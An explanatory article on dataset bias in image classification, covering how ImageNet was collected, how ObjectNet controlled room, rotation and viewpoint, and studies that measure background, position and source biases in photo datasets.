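# ObjectNet and dataset collection bias: how ImageNet's photographs differ from images taken under controlled everyday conditions

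## What ImageNet and ObjectNet are, and what dataset bias means

Image classification is the task of naming the object in a picture. For most of the 2010s, researchers measured progress on this task with ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs from the web, and by 2015 the best programs made fewer errors on it than a trained person. ObjectNet is a set of photographs that researchers from MIT and IBM published in 2019 to check how much of that success depended on the way people take pictures for the web. They paid people to photograph ordinary household objects in their own homes, in randomly chosen rooms and positions. Programs that did well on ImageNet did far worse on these pictures.

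### Classes, training images and test images

A classifier is a model that assigns a whole image one label from a fixed list of classes, such as "chair", "teapot" or "safety pin". A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs mostly match the correct labels for a set of training images. The developers then run the model on test images that were not used in training and count how many it labels correctly.

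A classifier ranks the classes by giving each one a score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct label ranks first, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label ranks in the first five. For example, a photograph might show a desk with a keyboard, a mug and a lamp, but have "lamp" as its only label in the dataset. A classifier that ranks keyboard first, mug second and lamp third fails on top-1 and passes on top-5. Top-5 is more lenient, and arguably fairer for cluttered pictures. Results often appear as error rates, which are 100 percent minus the accuracy.

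### Where ImageNet's photographs came from

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its class names from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. For example, a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammal. For each noun, the team sent the synonyms as queries to several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team also added words from higher in the hierarchy to the queries ("whippet" became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per class.

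Only about one in ten search results showed the right thing. To remove the rest, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare each image with a definition of the class and vote on whether it matched. Some classes need more votes than others, since people agree much faster about cats than about Burmese cats. The team therefore had at least ten workers vote on a first sample from each class and used their disagreements to estimate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. It then collected votes on each remaining image until confidence passed a set threshold. In a check of 80 classes, 99.7 percent of the labels were right.

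ImageNet grew to more than 14 million images in over 20,000 classes, but ImageNet scores nearly always refer to a smaller part of it, used in an annual competition that began in 2010. This benchmark has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so most published accuracies come from the validation images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the winning top-5 error as 28.2 percent in 2010, 16.4 percent in 2012 (achieved by AlexNet, the neural network that turned the field towards deep learning), 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017. A trained human's error is about 5 percent. The organisers closed the classification contest after 2017 because it had little left to measure.

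ImageNet's makers wanted variety, with objects shown in many positions, poses and viewpoints, surrounded by clutter and partly hidden by other things. They encouraged the workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter. To measure variety, they averaged all the pictures in a class, pixel by pixel. A varied class gives a grey blur, which compresses to a smaller file than the recognisable shape a uniform class gives. Deng and colleagues compared four animal classes in this way with the same classes in Caltech101, an older dataset, and ImageNet's averages were blurrier. But Caltech101's pictures also came from a web search, so the comparison couldn't reveal habits that web photographers share.

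### What people choose to photograph

Voting removes pictures with the wrong label, but it can't supply pictures that nobody took or uploaded. A person who photographs a chair to put online chooses a chair worth showing, a place to stand and a setting, and has very likely cleared the seat first. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet* (2019), trace the bias to this intent to share. Sites such as Flickr hold "images that users want to share online", so their collections are biased against many individual objects, backgrounds, rotations and lighting conditions that are common in everyday life.

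In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) noted that the object is almost always in the middle of the frame, and that nearly all the mugs in a Google image search for "mug" had the handle on the right. They call this capture bias, which arises because photographers take pictures of a given thing in similar ways. Keyword searches add selection bias because they return only certain kinds of picture. Torralba and Efros also compared the most typical cars from several datasets, and found that those from one older collection were mostly shown from the side, while those from ImageNet tended to be racing cars.

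Photographers favour canonical viewpoints, the angles from which an object looks most like itself. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) documents that these angles are overrepresented in datasets of real photographs as a result. *OOWL500* (2021) concludes that "professional photography" and pose biases are hard to remove from images collected on the web, so its dataset instead consists of photographs taken by a hovering drone, whose slight shake the paper describes as an advantage.

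A camera in a home has none of this help, because it records whatever chair is there from wherever the camera happens to be. MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models* gives an example from Boris Katz, one of ObjectNet's makers, who wants a robot to recognise an upside-down chair on the floor and not call it a backpack.

ImageNet can still be a good sample for some purposes. A program that sorts the pictures people upload to a photo-sharing site should learn the habits of those people. Torralba and Efros remark that it makes little sense to talk of a bias-free picture of the visual world without saying who is looking and for what purpose, and any useful definition of dataset bias has to account for both.

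### Dataset bias, confounds, controls and distribution shift

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the images in a dataset and the images a model will be used on. For example, the web has many photographs of chairs standing upright in dining rooms and very few of chairs lying on their sides in bathrooms, though both deserve the label "chair." A dataset collected from the web is therefore biased for a household robot that will eventually come across a toppled chair.

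The word "systematic" matters in that definition because more pictures from the same source would even out chance differences but would also add more upright chairs in dining rooms. Making datasets larger has not removed the bias so far. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), neural networks could almost always tell which large dataset a picture came from, even after the researchers reduced the picture to outlines or to boxes around its objects.

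A confound is a feature that correlates with the correct label in the data but is not part of what the label means. The dining room is a confound for "chair", and a classifier can score well by relying on it. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs of chairs, 90 of them in dining rooms, and 100 photographs of hammers, 10 of them in dining rooms. A rule that ignores the object and answers "chair" for every dining room and "hammer" otherwise gets 90 chairs and 90 hammers right, which is 90 percent accuracy.

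Real classifiers do learn rules of this sort. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call them shortcuts. Their standard example is a network that classifies cows well on grass but can fail when the cow is on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common in some hospitals than in others.

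An ordinary test set will not reveal any of this, because developers usually split a single pool of images at random into training and test sets, so both contain the same confound. Geirhos and colleagues show the effect with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned where the stars were.

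Most experimental sciences address this problem with controls. In an image dataset, a control is a property of the image, such as the room, that the collectors set at random so that it can't be used to predict the object's class. In symbols, P(room | class) = P(room), which means that knowing the object is a chair doesn't change the probability of each room. If each of the 100 chairs and 100 hammers is assigned at random to one of four rooms, about 25 chairs and 25 hammers end up in the dining room. Guessing "chair" in the dining room and "hammer" elsewhere then gets about 25 chairs and 75 hammers right, or 100 out of 200, which is no better than tossing a coin. A classifier that relies on the chair itself does as well as before.

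A control affects only the property it covers, and Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their classes still tend towards certain colours and that some objects are more likely than others to be in somebody's hand. A test set with random rooms and rotations also differs systematically from daily life, since chairs in real homes mostly stand upright and few of them are in the bathroom. By the definition above, this difference is itself a bias, though one the makers chose. Such a set is good for finding out whether a classifier relies on the room but, taken alone, is a poor guide to how often the classifier will be wrong in an average house.

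Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of images a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on. If P(x, y) is the probability of encountering image x with label y, there is a shift whenever P(x, y) differs between training and testing. Training on upright chairs in dining rooms and testing on toppled chairs in bathrooms is a shift. A biased dataset guarantees a shift as soon as the model is put into use. A shift can also occur later even if the dataset was unbiased, for example when a household buys new furniture.

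### ObjectNet in brief

Andrei Barbu, David Mayo and six colleagues at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab presented ObjectNet at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2019. It has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet (the overlap classes). Mechanical Turk workers took the photographs at home, following instructions that controlled the room in the background (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), the object's rotation (one of 50 orientations) and the camera's viewpoint (top, 45 degrees or side). The pictures are otherwise easy, with the object near the middle and seldom much obscured. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids tuning a model's parameters on the images. On ObjectNet's images of the overlap classes, classifiers trained only on ImageNet images scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet.

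In the original paper, Barbu and colleagues call their classifiers "detectors", a term that usually means models that also locate objects within the image. They also call ImageNet's 50,000 validation images its test set.

ObjectNet is also easy to confuse with ObjectNet3D, a different dataset that Xiang, Kim and colleagues (2016) released from Stanford three years earlier. ObjectNet3D pairs 90,127 images in 100 categories with three-dimensional computer models of the objects, so that a program can learn to work out an object's shape and pose. Nearly all of its images come from ImageNet, so it inherits the photographic habits that ObjectNet was built to remove. A score on one dataset can't be used to infer a score on the other.

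A drop of 40 points or more matters to anyone who relies on a classifier. Someone building a similar test set has to find out which viewpoints, rooms and objects are most common in the existing photographs, because controlling a property that already varies freely achieves little. They also have to get thousands of strangers to put their belongings in odd places and photograph them correctly, and consider whether a cheaper or more lifelike method would do. Someone judging a score needs to know which classes and which measure it is based on. Other questions are how much of the drop comes from room, rotation and viewpoint and how much from unfamiliar objects or poor cameras, whether models built since 2019 have closed the gap, and how well people do on the same pictures. The hardest question is what a buyer or an engineer can learn about errors in ordinary use from a score on deliberately strange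 photographs.

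## Finding which viewpoints, backgrounds and objects a dataset favours

Researchers can't measure a dataset's biases by comparing it directly with the visual world. Torralba and Efros note that the world would have to take the form of another dataset, which could also be biased. Researchers therefore compare datasets with one another, which shows whether they differ, or measure one property, such as where the object sits in the frame.

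### Telling datasets apart

In a 2011 experiment called Name That Dataset, Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 well-known datasets, including ImageNet, an image came from. They used 1,000 training images from each dataset. If all 12 were fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could only guess, and would be right about 8 percent of the time. Its best accuracy on new images was 39 percent, with no sign of levelling off as the training sets grew.

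Some of that is unsurprising, because a few of the datasets specialised in city scenes and others in single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test on cars alone, cropped from the images of five datasets to remove most of the surroundings. The classifier still identified the right dataset from the car itself 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

The accuracy has a simple interpretation when there are two datasets of equal size. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of each kind of image x in the two, the best possible accuracy is

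½ + ¼ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all kinds of image. For example, suppose that 70 percent of the pictures in one dataset are indoor scenes and 30 percent in the other, and that they differ in nothing else. The sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the best accuracy is 0.5 + 0.2, or 70 percent. The rule that achieves it is to name the first dataset for every indoor picture and the second for every outdoor one. A real classifier may miss differences that exist, so its accuracy on new images sets a minimum for how much the datasets differ. A low score can just mean a weak classifier.

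*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with much stronger classifiers and far larger datasets. The main test used YFCC (100 million pictures from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from across the web) and DataComp (about a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls the web). Liu and He trained a neural network on a million images from each, and it correctly identified the source of 84.7 percent of new images, against 33.3 percent for guessing. They also tested all 20 combinations of three datasets from a set of six. Accuracy was above 62 percent for every combination and above 80 percent for 16 of them, with the highest score, 92.7 percent, for ImageNet, YFCC and CC.

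A network can also reach a high score by memorising its training images. To control for this, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone, so that no systematic difference could exist between them, and trained a network to tell them apart. It learned small training sets perfectly but was right only about a third of the time on new images. Anyone who runs the test on a new dataset should also run this control, because above-chance accuracy on random halves of one dataset means something is wrong with the test, such as near-identical copies of an image appearing in both the training and test images.

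### Image size as a giveaway

People find it hard to tell which dataset an image came from. Liu and He asked 20 researchers to sort 100 images each by dataset, and let them browse the labelled training images without a time limit. The researchers averaged 45.4 percent accuracy. A network with 7,000 parameters, a few ten-thousandths of the usual number, reached 72.4 percent. It would be odd for such a small network to do so much better than experts if the datasets differed mainly in what their pictures show.

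Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trace much of this accuracy to the size of the original image files. For example, DataComp has many small images, while CC has many around 640 pixels across. Researchers normally resize every image to the same dimensions, often 224 by 224 pixels, before giving it to a network. But resizing leaves faint traces in the pixels that depend on the original size, and a network can use them to identify the dataset.

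Saleknia and Sabokrou tested whether networks recognise a dataset by the traces that resizing leaves in its images. They trained three networks to tell apart images from YFCC, CC and DataComp, with accuracies of 84 to 87 percent, and then gave them computer-generated textures with no content. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, they assigned about half to CC. When the researchers shrank the real images to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them to 224 by 224, which disrupts the traces, accuracy fell to between 68 and 72 percent. They also trained networks on only the distortion from resizing, which they isolated by subtracting each original image from a copy that had been shrunk and enlarged again. These networks reached 88 to 89 percent, slightly more than the ones trained on normal images.

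Liu and He had also looked for such low-level traces. They blurred the images, added noise, altered the colours and lowered the resolution. Most of these changes lowered accuracy by less than ten points, so they concluded that low-level traces were not the main factor. The later experiments show that Liu and He tested too few kinds of corruption, but not that all of the remaining accuracy is an artefact. Shrinking an image to 112 pixels destroys real detail along with the traces, and the textures only show what a network does when it has no other cues.

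Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets differ only a little in content. They took descriptions of the images from DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of one picture, and used a standard algorithm to sort the descriptions into three groups. The groups matched the three datasets for 47 percent of the images. The same procedure matched the true classes for 82 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a small object dataset, so it can find categories when they are distinct.

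But this kind of grouping follows whatever varies most among the pictures, such as whether they show people or landscapes, and can miss a real difference between datasets that runs across those groups. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* reports a higher figure from a test that also avoids using pixels directly. A model wrote a one-sentence caption for every image, and a classifier trained only on the captions named the right dataset 63.8 percent of the time, or 66.1 percent with paragraph-length captions. Using only a list of the ImageNet objects in each picture gave 52 percent. Captions can hardly preserve traces of resizing, so most of that accuracy has to come from content. This suggests that the datasets do differ in what they show, but by much less than the 84.7 percent figure implies.

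The captions also show that YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has single products and graphics, often on plain backgrounds. DataComp pictures contain the fewest distinct objects, and the paper suggests this is because DataComp's makers kept images that resembled ImageNet's. If so, choosing images for their similarity to ImageNet also reproduces its bias toward single objects.

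### What a recognisable dataset costs a classifier

A dataset can be easy to recognise for reasons that do no harm. The average colour of an image is enough to identify its dataset 48.5 percent of the time, mainly because YFCC pictures are darker, and a good classifier should cope with slightly darker images. To see whether differences between datasets matter, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. For cars, the mean score was 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's cars scored 57.4 on ImageNet and an average of 34.4 on the other datasets.

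These drops reflect how hard each test set is as well as dataset bias. Classifiers that learned "person" from ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and an average of 33.9 on the other datasets, largely because two of those were easy, so the higher score doesn't show that ImageNet's pictures of people are unbiased. Torralba and Efros made a fairer comparison by keeping the test set fixed and changing the training set, and used it to work out how much a training image is worth outside its own dataset. For a car detector tested on PASCAL VOC, an older research collection, a picture from LabelMe, another such collection, was worth about a quarter of one from PASCAL VOC. They estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 from LabelMe.

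Like the comparison of ImageNet with Caltech101, these tests can't reveal biases that all the datasets share, so someone building a test set for a household robot should compare the candidate images with pictures from the robot's own camera. They should first resize and compress both sets in the same way, and it is sensible to report accuracy on captions as well as on pixels. The comparison will still combine all the differences into one number, so the next step is to measure each property separately.

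### Viewpoint

Counting viewpoints requires a record of how each object is turned towards the camera. ObjectNet3D, a Stanford dataset that is separate from ObjectNet despite the similar name, provides these records for many ImageNet photographs. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) use them in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* to show that ImageNet's classes have very different distributions of viewpoints, which follow from how adults usually come across each kind of object.

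Viewpoint can be a confound because its distribution differs between classes. For example, if the photographs showed bottles from the side and keyboards from above, the angle alone would help a classifier tell them apart. An average over the whole dataset can hide this, so an audit needs the distribution for each class.

Wang and colleagues filmed toys and household objects from many angles to study how much a variety of objects and views helps a network learn to recognise them. Their dataset, Toybox, has 12 classes with 30 physical objects in each, and a person wearing a camera turns every object through full revolutions by hand. They retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network on frames from Toybox, then tested it on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. With 1,100 frames per class, the top-1 error was 60.6 percent when the frames showed one object per class and 21.4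 percent when they showed 30. Extra views of each object helped less. With 12 objects per class, the error was 33.0 percent with one frame of each object and 24.8 percent with 40.

This suggests that a collector with a limited budget should look for more mugs before photographing the same mug from more sides. But the comparison somewhat understates the value of varied viewpoints, because the test photographs came from ImageNet and showed objects from its usual angles. A network that had learned what a mug looks like from below had little chance to use that knowledge.

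To test classifiers on the missing angles, researchers need pictures that web photographers rarely take. One way to get them is to render familiar objects on a computer in any pose. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) did this and found that strange poses easily fool neural networks. Rendering lets researchers change the pose and keep everything else the same, which is nearly impossible with photographs from the web. But a rendered object may also differ from a photograph in lighting and texture, so a failure on an unusual pose is evidence about pose only if the classifier recognises the same rendered object in an ordinary pose.

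### Background

The cleanest measurements of an object's background come from cutting and pasting parts of images. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They separated each object from its background, meaning everything else in the picture, and combined objects and backgrounds in new ways.

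Researchers measured how well an object's surroundings predict its label. They covered the objects in the training images, so that networks could learn only from the background, then tested the networks on both similarly covered images and the originals. The networks got around 40 to 50 percent right, compared with 11 percent for guessing among the nine classes. This shows that the backgrounds in ImageNet correlate with its labels closely enough for a network to learn from them, whether or not any particular classifier relies on them.

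To measure how much models rely on backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto the background of another picture. One version used backgrounds from the same class, so a dog might appear in another dog's garden. The other used backgrounds from a class chosen at random, so the dog might appear underwater. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

The same-class version controls for the damage that cutting and pasting does. ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet, classified 96.2 percent of the original pictures correctly, 82.3 percent with backgrounds from the same class, and 76.3 percent with random backgrounds. Of the 20-point drop between the original pictures and those with random backgrounds, 14 points were already lost with same-class backgrounds. The remaining 6 points are the background gap. Across the ImageNet-trained classifiers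 that Xiao and colleagues tested, this gap ranged from 6 to 14 points. For networks trained only on the pictures from the nine broad classes, it was 13 to 22 points. They tested whether the number of classes or the amount of training data explained the difference, and found that neither did.

Averages like these understate how much a single background can mislead a classifier. For 87.5 percent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. The backgrounds came from other real pictures, but the researchers had to search for the worst match, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a house.

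Training can reduce a network's reliance on surroundings. When a network was trained on objects with random surroundings, its accuracy on surroundings alone fell to 15 percent, close to guessing. It also did 17.3 points better on the randomly pasted test pictures than a network trained on the originals. But it was less accurate on ordinary images, where the surroundings help. More accurate classifiers also tended to lose less accuracy when the surroundings changed.

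Seven of the nine classes are animals, so the figures are limited evidence about furniture and kitchenware. Fish are tied to water, and insects to leaves, much more strongly than mugs are to kitchens. The gap for mugs could therefore be smaller, and anyone building a household test set would need to measure it on household classes.

### Size and position

An object's position and size in the picture are easier to measure, because many ImageNet images come with a box that annotators drew around the object. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) uses these boxes to give each class two scores. The size score is the area of the box divided by the area of the image, averaged over the class. For example, a box of 112 by 112 pixels in an image of 224 by 224 has a size score of a quarter. The centre score is one minus the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets between the middle of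 the box and the middle of the image.

Most classes in ImageNet have a high centre score and a size score of about a half, and objects rarely appear in the corners. But toy shops fill the frame, balance beams have the smallest size score, and volleyballs are the furthest from the centre. Fatima and colleagues suspected that a classifier would learn more from the surroundings in classes with small, off-centre objects. They erased the objects, filled the holes with plausible scenery and counted how often a classifier still gave the original label. It did so more often for those classes, although the correlation was weak.

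They then built test images in which they could set size, position and background separately. They cut out the box around each object, shrank it to one of three sizes and pasted it in the centre or top right corner of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The background came either from the same picture, with the original object erased, or from a random one. The table gives the top-1 accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-50 that scores 80.2 percent on the normal validation images.

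| Size of the pasted box | Centre, own scenery | Corner, own scenery | Centre, random scenery | Corner, random scenery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 pixels | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| 84 × 84 pixels | 62.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| 56 × 56 pixels | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

Moving a large object to the corner barely lowers this network's accuracy. Shrinking a centred object from the largest box to the smallest lowers accuracy by 27 points with the object's own scenery and by 44 points with random scenery. Size and background therefore can't be judged separately. A test set of small objects will make a classifier look more dependent on the background than a test set of close-ups would.

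The 6.8 percent in the bottom corner of the table comes from a hard test. A box of 56 pixels covers only a sixteenth of the image, its edges are visible, and the scenery can contain other objects that a person might reasonably name first. The test also lacks a version with random scenery from the same class, which Xiao and colleagues used to separate the effect of pasting from that of the background. But when Fatima and colleagues trained the network further on equal numbers of images of every size, position and kind of scenery, it got 54.5 percent right in that hardest condition. The information needed for a correct answer was therefore often in the picture, so much of the original failure must come from what the network had seen in its earlier training.

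Common training procedures that crop, mix and partly erase images at random, so that networks see more variety, helped less. A ResNet-50 trained this way did better than a plain one on small objects in the centre, but worse on objects in the corner against random backgrounds. There, at the smallest object size, its accuracy was 4.5 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the plain network. A new test set should include the box around each object, because without it nobody can later tell whether a classifier failed because the object was rotated or because it was small. Even ObjectNet, which controls rotation, keeps its objects near the centre.

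### Which photographs and objects got in

The choice of what to include also biases a dataset. Liu and He describe many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as fine-grained animal species. A classifier's ImageNet score therefore depends a good deal on how well it separates animals that look alike, which helps little in recognising household objects such as spatulas. ImageNet gives these objects less coverage, and 200 of ObjectNet's 313 classes have no counterpart among those 1,000.

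ImageNet's photographs are also old. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, studied the camera information stored in the image files of 13 datasets and found that most of ImageNet's pictures date from before 2009, so the phones it shows are from that time too. When they photographed modern phones, the only classifiers to recognise them were versions of CLIP that used written class names and had no further training on ImageNet. CLIP is a kind of network trained to match web pictures with their captions. Unusual angles can't explain the other classifiers' failures, because the researchers had placed the phones in ordinary positions on a plain grey cloth. A collector who finds low accuracy on a class in a new test set should check whether the object's design has changed before attributing the errors to the room or the object's rotation.

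Across the 13 datasets, camera settings cluster around a few common values, and most pictures come from well-lit places. Between 50 and 80 percent of the pictures were taken on automatic settings, which usually produce a well-exposed picture. To test classifiers outside that range, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed ten kinds of object under two levels of light, with hundreds of combinations of shutter speed, aperture and light sensitivity. Most classifiers scored well below their ImageNet accuracy on the whole set, but eight of the ten best matched or beat it on the well-exposed pictures alone. Camera information is a limited source because many websites strip it from the files. Only 3.8 percent of the ImageNet files in the study had all three settings.

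Labels can also favour one word over another. Torralba and Efros give the example of one annotator writing "grass" where another writes "lawn". Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most classifiers labelled their cups as mugs and their laptops as notebooks, because ImageNet uses these labels inconsistently, so they counted either answer as correct. A test set that accepts only one answer will count some differences in wording as recognition errors.

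Finally, a dataset defines a class partly through its pictures of other things. If every picture of water also has a boat in it, a classifier can find boats by finding water, and only pictures of lakes and rivers without boats will correct it. Torralba and Efros tested this with car and person detectors by replacing the test images that didn't contain the object with a mixture of such images from six datasets. Detectors trained on three of the datasets lost between 15 and 22 percent of their score. Those trained on ImageNet lost nothing, which the researchers attributed to the variety of its other pictures. ImageNet's size is an advantage here because a larger dataset has room for more of that variety.

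### Auditing a new dataset

All of these measurements require someone to decide first what to look for. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) offers a way to search for biases that nobody has thought of. For example, it shows that about 75 percent of ImageNet's pictures labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show the animal on a beach and only 15 percent show it underwater, where it spends most of its life.

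ConceptScope starts with CLIP's internal representation of each part of an image, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild this list from a much larger set of features, of which only a few may be active at once. This limit tends to produce features that each stand for one recognisable thing, such as sand, a shell or a necklace. For each feature, the tool collects the images that activate it most strongly and has a language model write a short description.

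To work out which features belong to the object, the tool then hides parts of the picture and measures how well CLIP's description still matches the class name. Suppose the match is 0.30 for a whole turtle picture, 0.20 with the shell hidden and 0.27 with only the shell visible. The shell's necessity is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, its sufficiency is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9, and its alignment score is the average of the two, 1.2. If the match is 0.29 with the sand hidden and 0.15 with only the sand visible, the sand's alignment score is about 0.77. ConceptScope averages these ratios over all images in the class. Features that score well above the class's mean count as part of the object, and the rest count as context. A context feature becomes a "bias concept" when its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context features.

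Choi and Lim tested the tool on datasets with known biases. The makers of Waterbirds deliberately paired kinds of bird with land or water scenes. For each bias in that dataset, all of the top ten images the tool retrieved showed the right background. On NICO++, a harder collection, 73 to 74 percent of the retrieved images did, compared with 60 to 67 percent for the best earlier method. In the ordinary datasets they examined, including ImageNet, the tool found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class.

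Researchers can also use the results to divide an existing test set into easier and harder parts. Choi and Lim split each class according to whether the object's own features and the usual context were strong or weak, and ran 34 ImageNet-trained classifiers on the four groups. Accuracy was highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. The classifiers did better when only the object's features were strong than when only the context was, which suggests that context mattered less than the object itself. This is an inexpensive check to run before paying for new photographs, but it can use only the unusual pictures already in the test set.

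To decide whether sand is a bias in turtle pictures, ConceptScope compares it with other context features in those pictures, not with sand in pictures of other classes. If half the pictures in every class contained a wooden table, the tool could report the table as a bias for each class, even though it wouldn't help predict the label. Before treating a reported feature as a confound, an auditor should check that it is more common in that class than in others. The threshold is also relative to the class, so a short list of bias concepts doesn't prove that a class is varied.

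Other gaps come from how the tool works. It can only find what CLIP represents, and Choi and Lim report weaker results on textures and emotions than on objects. It locates features on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, which is too coarse for small things. Viewpoint and rotation are a particular problem because the necessity test hides a region of the picture, and the fact that a chair is upside down isn't located in any one region.

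A person can estimate how common those properties are by counting them in a random sample. ObjectNet's three viewpoints are easy to tell apart by eye, and so are its four rooms. If a share p of n randomly chosen pictures has some property, the true share in the dataset will usually lie within about 2√(p(1 − p)/n) of p. If 75 of 100 chair pictures are taken from the side, the true share is probably between roughly 66 and 84 percent, which is precise enough to show that side views dominate. Counting several classes takes a few hours, but covering all 313 of ObjectNet's classes would take 31,300 pictures. It therefore makes sense to run the automatic tools first and count by hand in the classes where the confound would distort results most.

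## Designing and running a controlled photo collection

After an audit identifies the habits web photographers share, a collector can try to avoid them. According to MIT News, ObjectNet's makers wanted to eliminate three: showing objects head-on, in iconic positions, and in expected settings, such as plates stacked in a kitchen. They spent three years working out the method and building an app to guide the workers, and another year gathering the photographs. In an interview, Barbu and colleagues said the hardest part was finding a principled way to collect the data and making sure the workers weren't gaming the system.

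### Choosing the classes

Barbu and colleagues started with 420 classes of common household objects and removed 107. They dropped 52 because too few homes have them, golf clubs for example. The other 55 were unsuitable for posing. Sixteen were hard to move, such as beds, and eight were unsafe to handle, such as fire alarms. Ten confused the workers, who had trouble agreeing on what an armband is, for example. Five raised privacy concerns, and two were living things. These counts total 41, and some classes had more than one problem, so the paper leaves at least 14 of the 55 removals unexplained. The remaining 313 classes include air fresheners and ziploc bags.

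The rule about moving objects saves effort and also prevents a confound. If workers could photograph beds only in bedrooms, the room would be confounded with the class "bed", and random assignment could not fix this. Researchers can control the room only for objects that people can carry between rooms.

Barbu and colleagues also wanted classes that weren't too similar to one another, but the final list still separates mugs from drinking cups, notebooks from notepads, and men's dress shoes from women's. Such pairs cause the same labelling problem as ImageNet's cups and mugs. It is easier to merge similar classes, or to agree on which second answers to accept, before anyone takes a photograph.

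The choice of classes also determines which models the dataset can test. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet contain 18,574 of ObjectNet's images. The other 31,426, or 63 percent, show objects that an ImageNet-trained classifier has no label for. Someone who only wants to test such classifiers should spend the whole budget on classes from ImageNet's list.

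### Rooms, viewpoints and rotations

For each photograph, the software randomly chose one of four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations. To get the rotations, Barbu and colleagues spread points evenly over a sphere and moved those near the equator or a pole exactly onto it. If a chair is at the center of the sphere, each point marks where the top of the chair should aim. The chair is upright at the north pole, upside down at the south pole and flat at the equator. Moving the points probably made the poses easier to hold, since a chair lying on its back is steadier than one tilted at 70 degrees.

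The three controls give 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations for each class, but the average class has only about 160 images. Most combinations must therefore be empty. Some also receive more than one image by chance, so the expected number with at least one is

600 × (1 − (1 − 1/600)¹⁶⁰) ≈ 140.

About 460 of the 600 combinations, or 77 percent, have no photograph. For example, there may be no side view of an upside-down hammer in a washroom.

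The design balances each control separately, so the controls still work despite the empty combinations. A typical class has about 40 images in each room and about 53 from each viewpoint, so knowing the room or the viewpoint doesn't help a classifier guess the class. But the gaps limit how finely anyone can break down a score. The table shows the number of images for each kind of question and the approximate margin of error if a classifier is right half the time.

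| Accuracy for | Images in a typical class | Margin, in points | Images in all 313 classes | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One viewpoint | 53 | 14 | 16,667 | 0.8 |
| One room | 40 | 16 | 12,500 | 0.9 |
| One rotation | 3 | too few images | 1,000 | 3 |
| One combination of all three | 0.3 | too few images | 83 | 11 |

ObjectNet can therefore show whether a classifier does worse in bedrooms overall, but only roughly whether it does worse on chairs in bedrooms. It can't show which rotation of a chair is hardest. There are even fewer images for testing ImageNet-trained classifiers, because the overlap classes have only about 31 per combination. The true margins are also somewhat wider than these, since many photographs come from the same worker and share a camera and a home.

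Photographing every combination of controls once in every class would take 187,800 images, nearly four times as many as ObjectNet has. Using only six rotations (upright, upside down and four ways of lying flat) would reduce the number of combinations to 72, so 160 images per class would give about two for each. Six rotations are therefore better than 50 for a collector who wants to know how the controls act together, for instance whether a high camera makes an upside-down object harder to recognise.

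### Instructing workers without showing them pictures

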